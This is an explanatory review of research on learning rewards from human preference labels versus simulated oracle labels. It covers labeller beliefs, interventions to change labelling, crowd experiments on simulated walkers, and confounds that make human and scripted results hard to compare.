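The human labels in this comparison came from the paper's authors, who followed written instructions. For AntMaze, the instructions told them to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. The comparison therefore shows that written instructions can include criteria that a formula leaves out, but not how often people would notice direction without being told to. The benchmark's AntMaze reward is zero except near the goal, so many pairs should tie, and some of the disagreement may only reflect how the script breaks ties.

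### What labellers expect of the agent

Regret measures a segment against an agent that acts perfectly from then on. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that a labeller may have a less capable agent in mind. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but not for one that might go over the edge.

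Their model keeps the form of the regret rule and replaces optimal behaviour with the behaviour that the labeller expects:

score of an action = expected total after taking it − expected total before choosing

Suppose the cliff road saves 10 points and a fall loses 100. A labeller who thinks the chance of falling is 5% expects to lose 5 points on average from falls, and prefers the cliff road. A labeller who thinks the chance is 20% expects to lose 20 points, and prefers the long road. The two labellers have the same reward function and see the same clips, but they give opposite labels.

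Dandekar and colleagues used driving-simulator videos to test whether such beliefs affect real labels. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

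People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

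The analysis also left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers trimmed these to 46 per group and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video may also have made people more worried about accidents in general, without changing what they expected of this particular car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers as showing more concern about safety, but this result fits both explanations. The study is decent evidence that what labellers have just watched can change their labels, and weaker evidence that beliefs about the agent are the reason.

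Such a change isn't necessarily an error. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that made a random move half the time. Labels that allowed for the random moves led to an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

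### Changing how people label

If people don't follow the rule an algorithm assumes, researchers can change the algorithm or try to change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly using the same delivery-van task. They always taught participants the reward function, so the aim was to change how people turned it into preferences, not what they valued.

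In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return, called the "score", next to each path, and another saw the regret, called the "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on pairs with feedback. They then answered a direct question about it, such as which path had the highest "score so far". In a follow-up, participants learned the rule in the van game, then gave labels in a new spaceship game with different rewards.

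The lightest intervention changed only the question. The control group was asked which path they preferred. Other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage judgments based on partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage judgments based on regret. A last version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. This randomness makes regret differ from the change in expected return, a related quantity that counts lucky results in a path's favor. The question meant to encourage judgments based on that change was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

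Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether each group's labels fitted the intended rule better than the control group's did. They also learned reward functions from many subsets of the labels and counted how often those functions led to near-optimal driving.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention / control) | Change in labels | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Towards the rule, p < 0.01 | Better |
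| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Towards the rule, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Towards the rule, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Towards the rule, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Towards the rule, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly towards the rule, p < 0.05 | Better |
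| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slight, not significant | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slight, not significant | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slight, not significant | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers and training them both had strong effects, while rewording the question did much less. The findings on learned rewards are weaker evidence than the findings on labels, because the researchers compared curves instead of running a statistical test. Showing people the numbers isn't useful in practice, because it requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal.

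The group that learned to follow partial return gave labels that fitted the algorithm's assumption much better, yet the rewards learned from those labels were worse. (The paper's conclusion says that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its results table marks this case as a failure.) Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, because its labels may not determine the reward function. For example, adding 2 to every reward leaves the labels for equally long segments unchanged but turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the van would do best by never arriving.

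People also seemed to find partial return less natural. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants trained with the van averaged 4.2 for agreement with the partial-return rule, and those taught regret averaged 6.3 for agreement with the regret rule. In the spaceship game, regret fitted the labels of untrained people better than partial return fitted the labels of people trained in it. That left little room for regret training to improve the fit, which may be why it had no clear effect there.

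Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that mental fatigue was also a factor. People taught regret before the spaceship game found it harder to stay focused than people taught partial return, and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, against 1.2 for the other group, so they were far from exhausted.

### What simulated teachers leave out

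Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that B-Pref's simulated errors are based on neither human data nor research into cognitive biases. They still call the benchmark a promising step, and they want better simulations so that researchers can test algorithms without a user study each time. The results from the delivery van support their objection. People there differed most clearly from the oracle by looking ahead to where a path was leading, which none of B-Pref's six teachers does.

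Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model of human feedback has to vary with the person, the situation and time. During a session, a person's energy and motivation can drop, and they learn more about the agent. B-Pref does not simulate fatigue in its teachers. A tired person might start choosing at random or fall back on a simpler rule, and these would affect the labels in different ways.

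Human comparisons also take time, which can make a label out of date even if the delay doesn't change the answer. A program compares clips almost immediately, so its labels describe the current agent. If a person takes a day to compare two clips, the agent keeps training in the meantime and may no longer behave the way the clips show.

Misunderstanding seems to be common. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of almost half their participants for poor comprehension or inattention (19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment), even though the game was simple and had just been taught to them. A person who thinks the van is supposed to collect sheep will give wrong labels consistently, unlike B-Pref's Mistake teacher. In the training experiment, 9 of 19 people in the control group failed the checks, compared with only 1 of 11 in the group taught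 regret. The training may have helped people understand the game as well as the rule, which makes it harder to say what changed their labels.

People also disagree with each other, whereas two copies of a simulated teacher share one reward function and differ only by chance. In work on language models cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Buyl and colleagues found that labellers have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. The van experiments can't measure this disagreement because, apart from one test question, no two people in the same group compared the same pair.

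### Whether a human label measures a preference

Like a computed label, a person's answer may not reliably measure what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe human labels as closer to survey answers than to observations of a stable preference, and cite D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, who treat label collection as survey design. They also cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A developer might want such answers, but they don't record what the person would otherwise have chosen.

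The question experiments offer some direct evidence because they changed only the wording and kept the rewards the same. Asking about immediate outcomes moved the labels slightly towards partial return. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage attention to the change in expected return moved the labels significantly towards regret instead. Researchers should be careful about treating answers as preferences when they can't predict how the question will affect those answers.

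However, the wording of the question had only a small effect. People took account of where each path left the van whichever question they were asked. This suggests that the labels reflect something fairly stable about how people judge behaviour, although each answer also depends on the question's wording.

Deciding which human answers to trust is harder when a task has no reward function. Researchers in the van studies could exclude anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, because they had written the reward function and knew this was the worst possible outcome. Without one, researchers have no formula for checking whether an unusual label is a misunderstanding or a genuine preference that nobody else shares.

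## What happens to training when people replace the simulated teacher

People and simulated teachers often label the same pair of clips differently, but this may not matter much for training. A reward model is trained on hundreds of labels, so many of them can change without affecting what the agent learns. Few researchers have tested this by training agents on both kinds of labels and comparing the results, and their experiments range from a single labeller to a crowd of 2,033.

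### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 comparisons from people, and trained others using 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from an oracle. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually slightly less effective than the oracle's. They were equally efficient on some tasks and half as efficient on others, where 700 comparisons from people trained an agent about as well as 350 from the oracle.

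These estimates are rough because each human curve comes from a single run. One of the researchers also labelled two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular.

On the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to run, training on people's preferences worked clearly better than training on the oracle's. The instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The handcrafted reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less. The improvement came partly from the rule the researchers wrote into the instructions, and a program that could measure whether the robot was upright could have applied the same rule.

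The other tasks were seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels for each. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes or disagreed with others labelling the same run. The contractors' uneven pace could also have concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the game.

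Two games departed from this pattern. In Q*bert, the agent taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing in that game. In the racing game Enduro, the agent taught by people outscored both the one taught by the oracle and one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it has little chance to discover what earns points, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing.

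Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300. The Enduro agent managed this for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed. Without a reward function, there was no simulated teacher to compare with, so the evidence is a set of videos. The researchers gave all the labels themselves. A person who understands the algorithm can evidently teach an agent this way, but the videos don't show how well an outsider would do.

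Ibarz and colleagues used Atari games again in 2018, in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*. Muslimani and Taylor's survey lists it with the 2017 paper among the four studies that used outside labellers without reporting how many. Readers therefore can't tell whether a result depends on one careful labeller or holds for many.

### A crowd teaches a simulated walker

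In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used far more labellers. They chose three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. The same two-legged robot has to stand in one task, walk in another and run in the third. For each task, they trained agents on human labels, on oracle labels and directly on the handcrafted reward.

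The agents first moved at random and explored for 10,000 steps. The researchers then collected labels in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, with the last round at step 190,000. Each round had 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people judged each pair by choosing one clip, calling a tie or answering "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs if the majority answered "cannot tell", which removed at most 27 pairs in a round. They drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to update the reward model, so each agent learned from 1,000 labels. After the last round, the agents trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

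In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 answers for three tasks with one robot.

Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the handcrafted reward. They divided each agent's score by that of the agent trained directly on this reward at the same point in training, then averaged the ratios over part of training. A normalized return of 1 means the agent roughly matched the directly trained agent over that period. The table shows averages over ten runs.

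| Task | Human labels, up to the last round | Oracle labels, up to the last round | Human labels, after the last round | Oracle labels, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels kept arriving, agents trained on people's labels performed almost as well as those trained on the oracle's. Once the labels stopped, the oracle-trained agents did better on all three tasks. The gap was moderate for walking and running but very large for standing, where the agents trained by people barely improved.

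### Why people did better at first

After the first round of labels, people were ahead of the oracle. This round is also the fairest comparison, because people and the oracle judged the same clips. No agent had yet received any information about its task, so all of them had behaved identically. Later, each agent produced its own clips, and the two teachers no longer saw the same behaviour.

Metcalf and colleagues fitted separate reward models to the two sets of first-round labels and trained an agent on each for 20,000 steps.

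| Task | Pairs where the crowd and the oracle gave the same label | Return with human labels | Return with oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The numbers for running are high because they compare the robot with an agent trained on the formula, which had also barely started learning to run. The robot could match that agent without being able to run.

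The crowd and the oracle agreed least on running, yet its two agents performed most alike. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that similar training results don't require similar labels, so how often a simulated teacher matches people isn't enough to judge it by. Part of the mismatch arose because the oracle never called a tie in this round, while the crowd often did, and each of those ties counted as a disagreement.

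Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain the crowd's early advantage. When an untrained robot flails in both clips, the oracle still picks a winner by a tiny margin, but people say neither is better. This explanation fits the success of B-Pref's Equal teacher on the four-legged robot. It remains a hypothesis because Metcalf and colleagues did not try an oracle with a tie threshold on the same clips.

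They tested whether pairs on which people agreed made better training data. After the first round, they trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 pairs with the least agreement. In that order, the returns were 0.56, 0.87 and 0.49 for walking, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44 for standing, and 1.08, 1.01 and 0.87 for running. Random pairs did best for walking and standing, while the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better for running. Removing disputed pairs can therefore lower returns, perhaps because the pairs that everyone agrees on are too easy for the reward model to learn much from them.

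### Why people fell behind later

Metcalf and colleagues believe that people become worse at guiding an agent as it approaches the target behaviour. Two clips of a robot that walks fairly well look much alike to people, but the oracle can still measure the difference. A reward model trained on the crowd's labels would be unreliable for the best behaviour, which the agent reaches only after labelling has stopped.

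The walking task supports this, because the crowd's labels matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds. Standing and running fit less well, because agreement improved slightly towards the end in both. Standing still had by far the largest drop in performance.

People also agreed with each other more as training went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. They take this as a sign that choosing became easier, which is hard to reconcile with their view that people struggled near the end.

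The low score for standing may have another explanation. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than they did for walking or running, yet standing had the lowest overall match with the oracle of the three tasks. People may have shared an idea of good standing that the oracle's formula leaves out. If so, the crowd taught its agents something slightly different, and the low score doesn't show that it taught them badly. The returns alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

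The walking task shows how poorly a score can reflect the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Pictures of an agent that people had taught to walk show both its feet off the ground at once, so it was running. Metcalf and colleagues add that the agent taught to run may never have lifted both feet at once, in which case the two behaviours had been swapped.

The walking instructions may have caused the mistake. Metcalf and colleagues took them from the 2017 experiments, where contractors were to look first at movement to the right and break ties by the height of the robot's centre. Neither criterion favours a walk over a run. The handcrafted reward doesn't seem to have penalised the mistake heavily either, since agents that people taught to walk earned an average of 0.80 after the last round.

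### The case for developing methods with synthetic labels

Metcalf and colleagues still defend synthetic labels for developing new methods and for testing which parts of a method matter. Their main reason is that agents trained on synthetic labels and agents trained on human labels learned at nearly the same rate until the last round of labels, so the oracle gave a good idea of how training with people would go up to that point. Human labels are also very expensive to collect, and their own study used 280,000 answers.

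They limit this defence themselves, calling the late gap "especially concerning" and warning that conclusions drawn from synthetic labels may not carry over to people. This limit is serious because anyone who uses the method wants the finished agent, which is where the two label sources differed most.

Developers use a simulated teacher mainly to decide whether one algorithm is better than another. The experiment also can't show whether human labels would change that decision, because Metcalf and colleagues trained only one preference-learning algorithm, a version of PEBBLE. Human labels could lower every algorithm's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact, or they could hurt some algorithms much more than others. Checking this requires training at least two algorithms, each separately with people and with a simulated teacher.

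### Whether the better method stays better

Two later studies provide such a check on a small scale. Muslimani and Taylor tested Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), which collects random behaviour, labels every step of it with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on that data before anyone compares clips. The reward model then starts out giving aimless behaviour low reward, so the teacher doesn't need to use comparisons to teach it this.

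On Cartpole, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, PEBBLE reached an average final return of 226 with 48 comparisons from a simulated teacher, and 534 with SDP added. Muslimani and Taylor then had 12 people teach Cartpole with the same number of comparisons and 7 people teach a simpler pendulum task with 40, including three people who did both. Each participant taught one agent with SDP and one without. On each task, the agents taught with SDP did significantly better in either final return or total return over training.

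Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP performed consistently on Cartpole whether the teacher was a person or a program. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from their published averages how close the match was, because the agents taught by people trained for 300,000 steps with large networks, while those in the main simulated experiment trained for 500,000 steps with smaller ones.

The participants also watched examples of success and failure and did a practice round. They received detailed advice, some of it close to a formula, such as to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher even if both were poor. Twelve of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning.

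Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups and take this to suggest that the method suits a wide range of users. But the study had so few participants that only very large differences would have been significant. On Cartpole, agents taught by men had a total return of about 11,800 over training, compared with about 8,700 for agents taught by women (p = 0.085). That gap could be due to chance, but the result is little evidence that the groups were equal.

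Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used ratings instead of comparisons. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good. Their algorithm, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If clips rated 0, 1 and 2 receive predicted ranks of 1, 0 and 2, the loss is

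[(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²] / 3 = 0.67

and it falls to zero when the order is right. An older method, RbRL, requires fixed boundaries between the classes and pushes the predicted totals in each class towards the middle of its range. R4 lets clips in the same class differ, as long as the classes stay in order.

With simulated ratings, agents trained with R4 learned faster or reached higher final returns than those trained with RbRL on all three tasks where both methods used a fixed set of clips. Eight people then rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. Kharyal and colleagues used 100 ratings per person for each task, and trained five agents from each person's ratings with each method.

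| Task | People | Final return with R4 | Final return with RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 stayed ahead even though people used the scale very differently. They chose to use between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Simulated ratings gave slightly better results than human ones.

The clips in this study came from agents that had already trained on the handcrafted reward, so they included successful behaviour from the start. Unlike the walker's labels, the ratings didn't have to guide an agent from random movement to skill. The design is good for comparing two ways of learning from ratings, but it can't show the late decline that Metcalf and colleagues found, because nobody rates new clips as the agent improves.

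In both studies, the method that did better with simulated feedback also did better with people. This is the best evidence here for the usual practice of developing a method with a simulated teacher. But it comes from only two pairs of methods, on simple tasks, and both times the researchers were testing their own method against an older one.

### Very few labels, or continuous ones

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) starts from numerical feedback that people give in real time while the agent acts. A person's standards can drift during a session, so the same number may mean different things at different moments. Pref-GUIDE compares only behaviour from within a short window, drops ambiguous cases, and turns the rest into preferences. A second version combines several users' reward models by voting.

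Ji and Chen report that in three environments both versions beat methods that learn directly from the numbers, and that the voting version even beat dense rewards designed by experts. Dense rewards are usually hard to beat because they score every step instead of only the final outcome, which guides the agent throughout. The result agrees with those from Ant and Enduro, where people's judgements also guided the agent better than a designer's formula.

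Other researchers try to use very few labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on a fixed store of recorded behaviour and begin with 10 labelled pairs of clips. A network trained on everyday videos of people turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar numbers. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the smallest total difference between matched items, then estimates which labelled clips each unlabelled clip resembles. If clip C resembles the preferred clip in a labelled pair and clip D resembles the other, the method labels C as better than D. On the locomotion tasks, it expands the 10 labels to as many as 10,000.

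Luu and colleagues used labels computed from the reward function in most of their simulated experiments. The exception was hopper-medium-replay, a collection of recorded Hopper behaviour, for which they used human labels from Kim and colleagues (2023) because computed labels had failed with every method they compared, even when there were many of them. With human labels, their method reached a normalized score of 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 of an agent trained on the true reward.

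Luu and colleagues don't explain this striking result for human labels. One possibility is that a person would notice the robot is about to fall even when the reward within the short clip looks good. But human labels alone were not enough, and the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much. On the same dataset, the plain method without extra labels scored 36.5, and one of the other methods scored only 1.3.

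Luu and colleagues report an average score of 92.8 over four locomotion datasets. One of the four scores comes from human labels and the other three from a simulated teacher, so the average does not test either label source on its own.

They also taught a real robot arm to lift a banana using 5 human comparisons and to open a drawer using 10. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the banana and 7 of 10 with the drawer. A method that used the same comparisons without the extra labels succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts on each task. Differences of two or three attempts could easily be luck. Still, this test measured whether the robot did the job rather than how much reward a formula gave it.

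### Grading people with the oracle's formula

Agents taught by people usually score somewhat lower than agents taught by a simulated teacher, but the gap depends heavily on the task. It was small for Kharyal and colleagues' ratings and for most of the 2017 robots, and large for the standing walker. Agents taught by people did better on Ant and Enduro, in the first round with the walker, and on hopper-medium-replay. In most of these cases, the handcrafted reward gave the agent poor guidance, either because the agent succeeded too rarely or because its early behaviours differed little in quality.

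However, most of these scores come from the same handcrafted reward that produced the simulated labels. This favours the simulated teacher, as with the robot that lost points for walking instead of tumbling. Kharyal and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to clips with nearly equal rewards, and they value this as a sign of preferences that the reward function misses. But they graded the resulting agents with that same reward function, so satisfying those preferences could not raise an agent's score.

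Because of this bias, a lower score for agents trained by people is harder to interpret than a higher one. A lower score may come from worse teaching or a different goal, but a different goal can't explain a higher score, as on Ant, because the score measures how well the agent meets the oracle's goal.

In a fairer test, new viewers would watch the finished agents without knowing who had taught them and judge which did the task better. Metcalf and colleagues had enough people to do this. They could have asked whether the robots that people had taught to stand really stood worse, and whether viewers would count the other robot's running as walking.

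## Why results from human and simulated labels are hard to compare

Grading by the oracle's formula is only one thing that can distort a comparison between people and programs. Studies often change several other things along with the label source, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the score. In an invented example, two methods, A and B, each train agents with oracle labels and with human labels.

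| | Oracle labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 60 |
| Method B | 80 | 70 |

Suppose a paper tests A with an oracle and compares the result with B's published score, which came from human labels. A seems to be 20 points ahead. With human labels for both, A is 10 points behind. The apparent lead mixes two effects:

90 − 70 = (90 − 60) + (60 − 70) = 30 − 10

Method A gains 30 from using an oracle's labels instead of people's. The difference between the methods is −10 when people label for both.

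The label source also affects the two methods differently. When people replace the oracle, A's score falls by 30 points and B's by only 10. This 20-point difference is the interaction between method and label source. If A had also lost 10 points, there would be no interaction, and A would be 10 points ahead with either source. The ranking reverses because the interaction is larger than A's lead with oracle labels. A developer who uses a simulated teacher to choose between methods therefore assumes that the interaction is too small to reverse the ranking.

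### A baseline that fell with scripted labels

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found an interaction of this kind. They trained agents offline, on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, with 100 to 500 human comparisons per dataset. Their own method, DPPO, has no reward model. It trains a network to predict which of two segments the teacher would prefer, and uses the predictions to label many more pairs. It then adjusts the policy so that its actions are closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the other.

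Both baselines learn rewards with Preference Transformer, but then train the agent with different offline algorithms, CQL and IQL. The table shows average scores on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Tasks | CQL, true reward | CQL, human labels | IQL, true reward | IQL, human labels | DPPO, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 85.1 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
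| Robotic hand with a pen (2) | 43.3 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen chores (2) | 11.8 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

An and colleagues then replaced the human labels with labels from a scripted oracle. DPPO and the IQL baseline did about as well as before, but the CQL baseline did much worse. They concluded that the two kinds of labels "should not be treated interchangeably".

Surprisingly, the baseline did worse with the supposedly perfect teacher. Both baselines use the same kind of reward model, so the difference probably comes from how CQL and IQL use the learned rewards. Testing only one of them would have led to the wrong general conclusion about whether the label source matters.

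DPPO had the highest average score with both human and scripted labels, followed by the IQL baseline and then the CQL baseline. A developer who used only scripted labels would have picked the same method but overestimated how badly the CQL baseline did. The scores are also noisy. On one Hopper dataset with human labels, DPPO averaged 73.2 and the IQL baseline averaged 59.7, but the baseline's standard deviation over five runs was 25.8, so the 13.5-point gap has a standard error of about 12.

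### Budgets, runs and settings

A difference in the number of labels can produce a gap in results that looks like an effect of the method. When An and colleagues varied the number of human labels on that Hopper dataset, the IQL baseline trained on 200 labels learned to stand still. A comparison between that baseline and a method trained on 500 synthetic labels would reflect the number of labels as much as any other difference between them.

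Human and simulated results often come from different numbers of runs too, as in the 2017 experiments, where each human curve showed a single run. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RbRL, seven non-experts taught the Cheetah robot, using ratings in one session and comparisons in another. One person's ratings produced an agent that ended with a reward below −10, while most agents ended above 20. White and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the task, and added a chart of the three most successful. This is understandable, but it selects people by the true reward after the fact, which is impossible on a task without one. It also removes the variation between people that such an experiment is supposed to measure.

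The same paper's simulated and human experiments differed in more than the label source. The simulated experiments followed B-Pref and used the Walker and Quadruped robots, while the human ones followed Christiano and colleagues and used Cheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. Either set can be used to test ratings against comparisons, but a difference in results between the sets could come from the tasks or the training algorithm rather than the label source.

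Tuning is harder to see in published results. Lee and colleagues optimised the settings of every algorithm separately for each B-Pref environment. They don't state which score they used to choose the settings, but the only performance measures they describe are the true return and the success rate. For PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks, they chose from four intervals between labelling sessions and five session sizes, or 20 combinations. At three to five seconds per answer, people would need 170 to 280 hours to label 10,000 comparisons for each combination. Without a reward function, they would also have no automatic score for picking the best one.

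Settings tuned with an oracle may also suit an oracle's labels better than a person's. An oracle's labels are always consistent, so it can be safe to fit the reward model very closely to them. With human labels, the same settings could make the reward model memorise mistakes. A drop in performance after switching to human labels may therefore be partly due to tuning, and retuning with human labels could fix that part.

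Studies with human labels also use the true reward for decisions such as how many labels to use. An and colleagues had 500 human comparisons for one Walker dataset but used only 100, because they found that the smaller set gave reasonable performance as measured by the benchmark's reward.

### Tasks that suit one label source

Lee and colleagues chose tasks with dense rewards because sparse rewards make exploration harder, which would complicate a benchmark about preferences. But a dense reward exists only where a designer has managed to express the goal as a number at every step, and an oracle's labels are best on these tasks.

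Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 when a block reaches its target and 0 at every other step. Two clips that end before the block arrives both total 0, so the oracle has no basis for choosing between them. A person can see that the arm pushes the block towards the target in one clip and knocks it off the table in the other. A benchmark of dense-reward tasks leaves out cases like this, where people would have a clear advantage.

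Tasks can also be left out because people find them hard to judge. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a method on nine simulated robot tasks with a simulated teacher, but on only five of them with volunteers. They left out three because the method solved them without any feedback. They left out the fourth, Anymal, in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the dog had obeyed. Both decisions make sense for running a useful experiment, but the second removes a task on which human labels would probably have done much worse than the simulated teacher's.

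### When an agent may not need the labels

Offline training can completely hide the difference between label sources. An offline agent can't try an action to find out what happens, so most offline algorithms keep it close to the recorded behaviour. If every step earns the same reward and episodes have a fixed length, no action is better than any other, and such an algorithm will roughly imitate the recordings. If most of the recordings show competent behaviour, the agent can score well after training on a reward that contains no information about the task. A wrong reward may also do little harm if the actions it favours are rare in the data.

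An and colleagues left out one of the three kitchen datasets because it contained only successful runs of nearly equal quality. Good labels could hardly help there, since even an agent copying runs at random would be copying successful ones.

The reported kitchen results show how much can depend on the algorithm. Switching from CQL to IQL raised the average by 43 points with the true reward and by 31 with human labels. For a given algorithm, the averages with the true reward and with human labels differed by 11 points or less. A study that used only CQL could have reported that human labels were as good as the true reward, although CQL did badly with both.

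In offline experiments, an agent trained on the true reward is not a reliable upper limit on performance. With the robotic hand, DPPO scored 75.7 using 100 human comparisons, while the better of the two algorithms trained on the true reward, CQL and IQL, scored 52.6. An and colleagues suspect that CQL and IQL struggle because the hand has 24 joints to control. DPPO also uses a different kind of training, so its higher score doesn't mean that 100 comparisons contain more information than the reward function that grades the agent.

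The benchmark itself can be wrong. An and colleagues excluded AntMaze after finding that its recordings were made with a new random goal in each episode, while the test environment always used the same goal. When they corrected the test, IQL's score with the true reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one maze. AntMaze scores obtained without this correction are poor evidence about any label source.

Not every offline dataset has this problem. On the Hopper dataset where the baseline stood still, the quality of the learned reward clearly mattered. Researchers can check each dataset by training one agent on a constant reward and another on the real labels, shuffled. If these agents do nearly as well as one trained on the unshuffled labels, researchers can't use the dataset to tell whether people or programs give better labels.

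### Simulating different kinds of feedback

Simulation is especially risky when the question is which kind of feedback to ask people for. White and colleagues argue for ratings partly because a comparison carries only one bit of information. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

- comparison without ties: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- rating with six classes: log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits

In one simulated Walker experiment, each method received 1,000 answers. Six-class ratings could carry up to 2,585 bits in total and comparisons up to 1,000, so the rating method started with an advantage.

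The limit applies only if the six classes are equally common. If 80% of the clips fall into one class and 4% into each of the other five, a rating carries on average

−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 5 × 0.04 × log₂ 0.04 ≈ 1.19 bits

which is not much better than a comparison. White and colleagues note that unbalanced ratings are a weakness of their method. More bits also didn't reliably produce better agents. On Walker, five or six classes beat comparisons, while on Quadruped two or three classes beat comparisons and larger numbers did worse. A two-class rating has the same one-bit limit as a comparison, so its success on Quadruped must have another cause.

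A likely cause is that a simulated rating shows roughly where a clip falls on the true reward scale. White and colleagues divided the largest possible range of reward for a segment evenly into classes. If totals run from 0 to 60 and there are six classes, a clip in the top class has a true total above 50. An oracle's comparison only shows which clip has the higher total, so both could be terrible. The learner isn't given the cut-offs between classes and has to estimate them from the share of clips in each class, but the cut-offs are fixed and every label is consistent with them.

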